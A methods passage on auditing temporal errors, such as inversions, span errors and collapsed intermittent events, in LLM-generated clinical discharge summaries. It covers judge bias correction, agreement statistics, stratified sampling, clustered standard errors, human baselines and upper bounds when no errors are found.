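Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is only slightly above 1. It can also mislead when an auditor compares two models but measures the detector on only one of them. On biology questions, for example, an AI judge's sensitivity plus specificity was 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's. Fiedler found that, in the worst case, using one correction for both models can lead an auditor to confidently pick the wrong one as better.

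Auditors should also measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each type of error, since a judge can be much better at catching wrong numbers than wrong order, as in the tests on summaries of novels. A single correction for both types would greatly underestimate how many ordering errors the judge had missed.

People who check claims by hand also need a suitable measure of agreement. Zhang and colleagues compared their AI judge's verdicts on tagged events with human verdicts. Kappa was 0.66, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.97. The two differ so much because only about 4% of the events had errors, which lowers kappa and lets agreement on correct events dominate AC1. The most informative figure is still the two-thirds agreement on the errors themselves. This is twice the number of errors that both found, divided by the sum of the numbers that each reported.

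### Choosing and counting the summaries

A record with no intermittent events can't produce a collapse error, so a random sample of records may contain few chances to observe one. *Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (2026), which rebuilt timelines from 40 discharge summaries, chose cases without regard to how much temporal information they contained. That is reasonable for measuring average performance, but an audit of collapses should favour records with remissions, relapses and treatments that stopped and restarted.

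The auditor must then weight the results to estimate the rate of collapses in ordinary records. Suppose records with many intermittent events make up 20% of a hospital's records but half of the sample. If 30% of summaries of these records contain a collapse, compared with 5% of the others, the rate in the sample is 17.5%. The estimate for the hospital is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%.

Each type of error should have its own denominator: comparable pairs for inversions, stated dates and durations for span errors, and intermittent events mentioned for collapses. Otherwise a model can score better just by including less detail. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries. Model A mentions 40 intermittent events and collapses 10 of them, while Model B mentions 200 and collapses 20. Model B makes twice as many collapse errors per summary, but it collapses only 10% of the intermittent events it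 mentions, compared with 25% for Model A. An audit should report both rates, because the rate per summary still matters to a doctor deciding whether a summary is safe to use.

Claims in the same summary aren't independent, because one misread date can make several of them wrong. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that accounted for this kind of clustering were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

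The size of the effect depends on how similar the claims within a summary are. With 50 summaries of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same summary, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as for independent claims. The 1,000 claims therefore give only as much precision as about 208 independent ones. Sakhawat and colleagues account for this by resampling whole passages, with all their pairs of events, to calculate confidence intervals. An audit can resample whole summaries in the same way, or whole patients if some have several summaries.

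The models being compared should also summarise the same records, since some records are harder than others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that comparing models question by question can be several times more powerful than comparing their averages.

The sample should include summaries written by people, from the same records and to the same length limit. Without them, a collapse rate of 10% could reflect a weakness in the model or records that are hard to summarise. The checkers shouldn't know who or what wrote each summary, because they might overlook an error in a colleague's summary that they would mark in a model's.

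An audit that finds no errors still leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. If a fraction r of summaries contain an error, the chance that n independent summaries are all free of errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. Finding no errors in 30 summaries is consistent with a rate of up to 10%, and it takes about 300 summaries without an error to bring the limit down to 1%. These limits assume that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 × n), and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 500 summaries.
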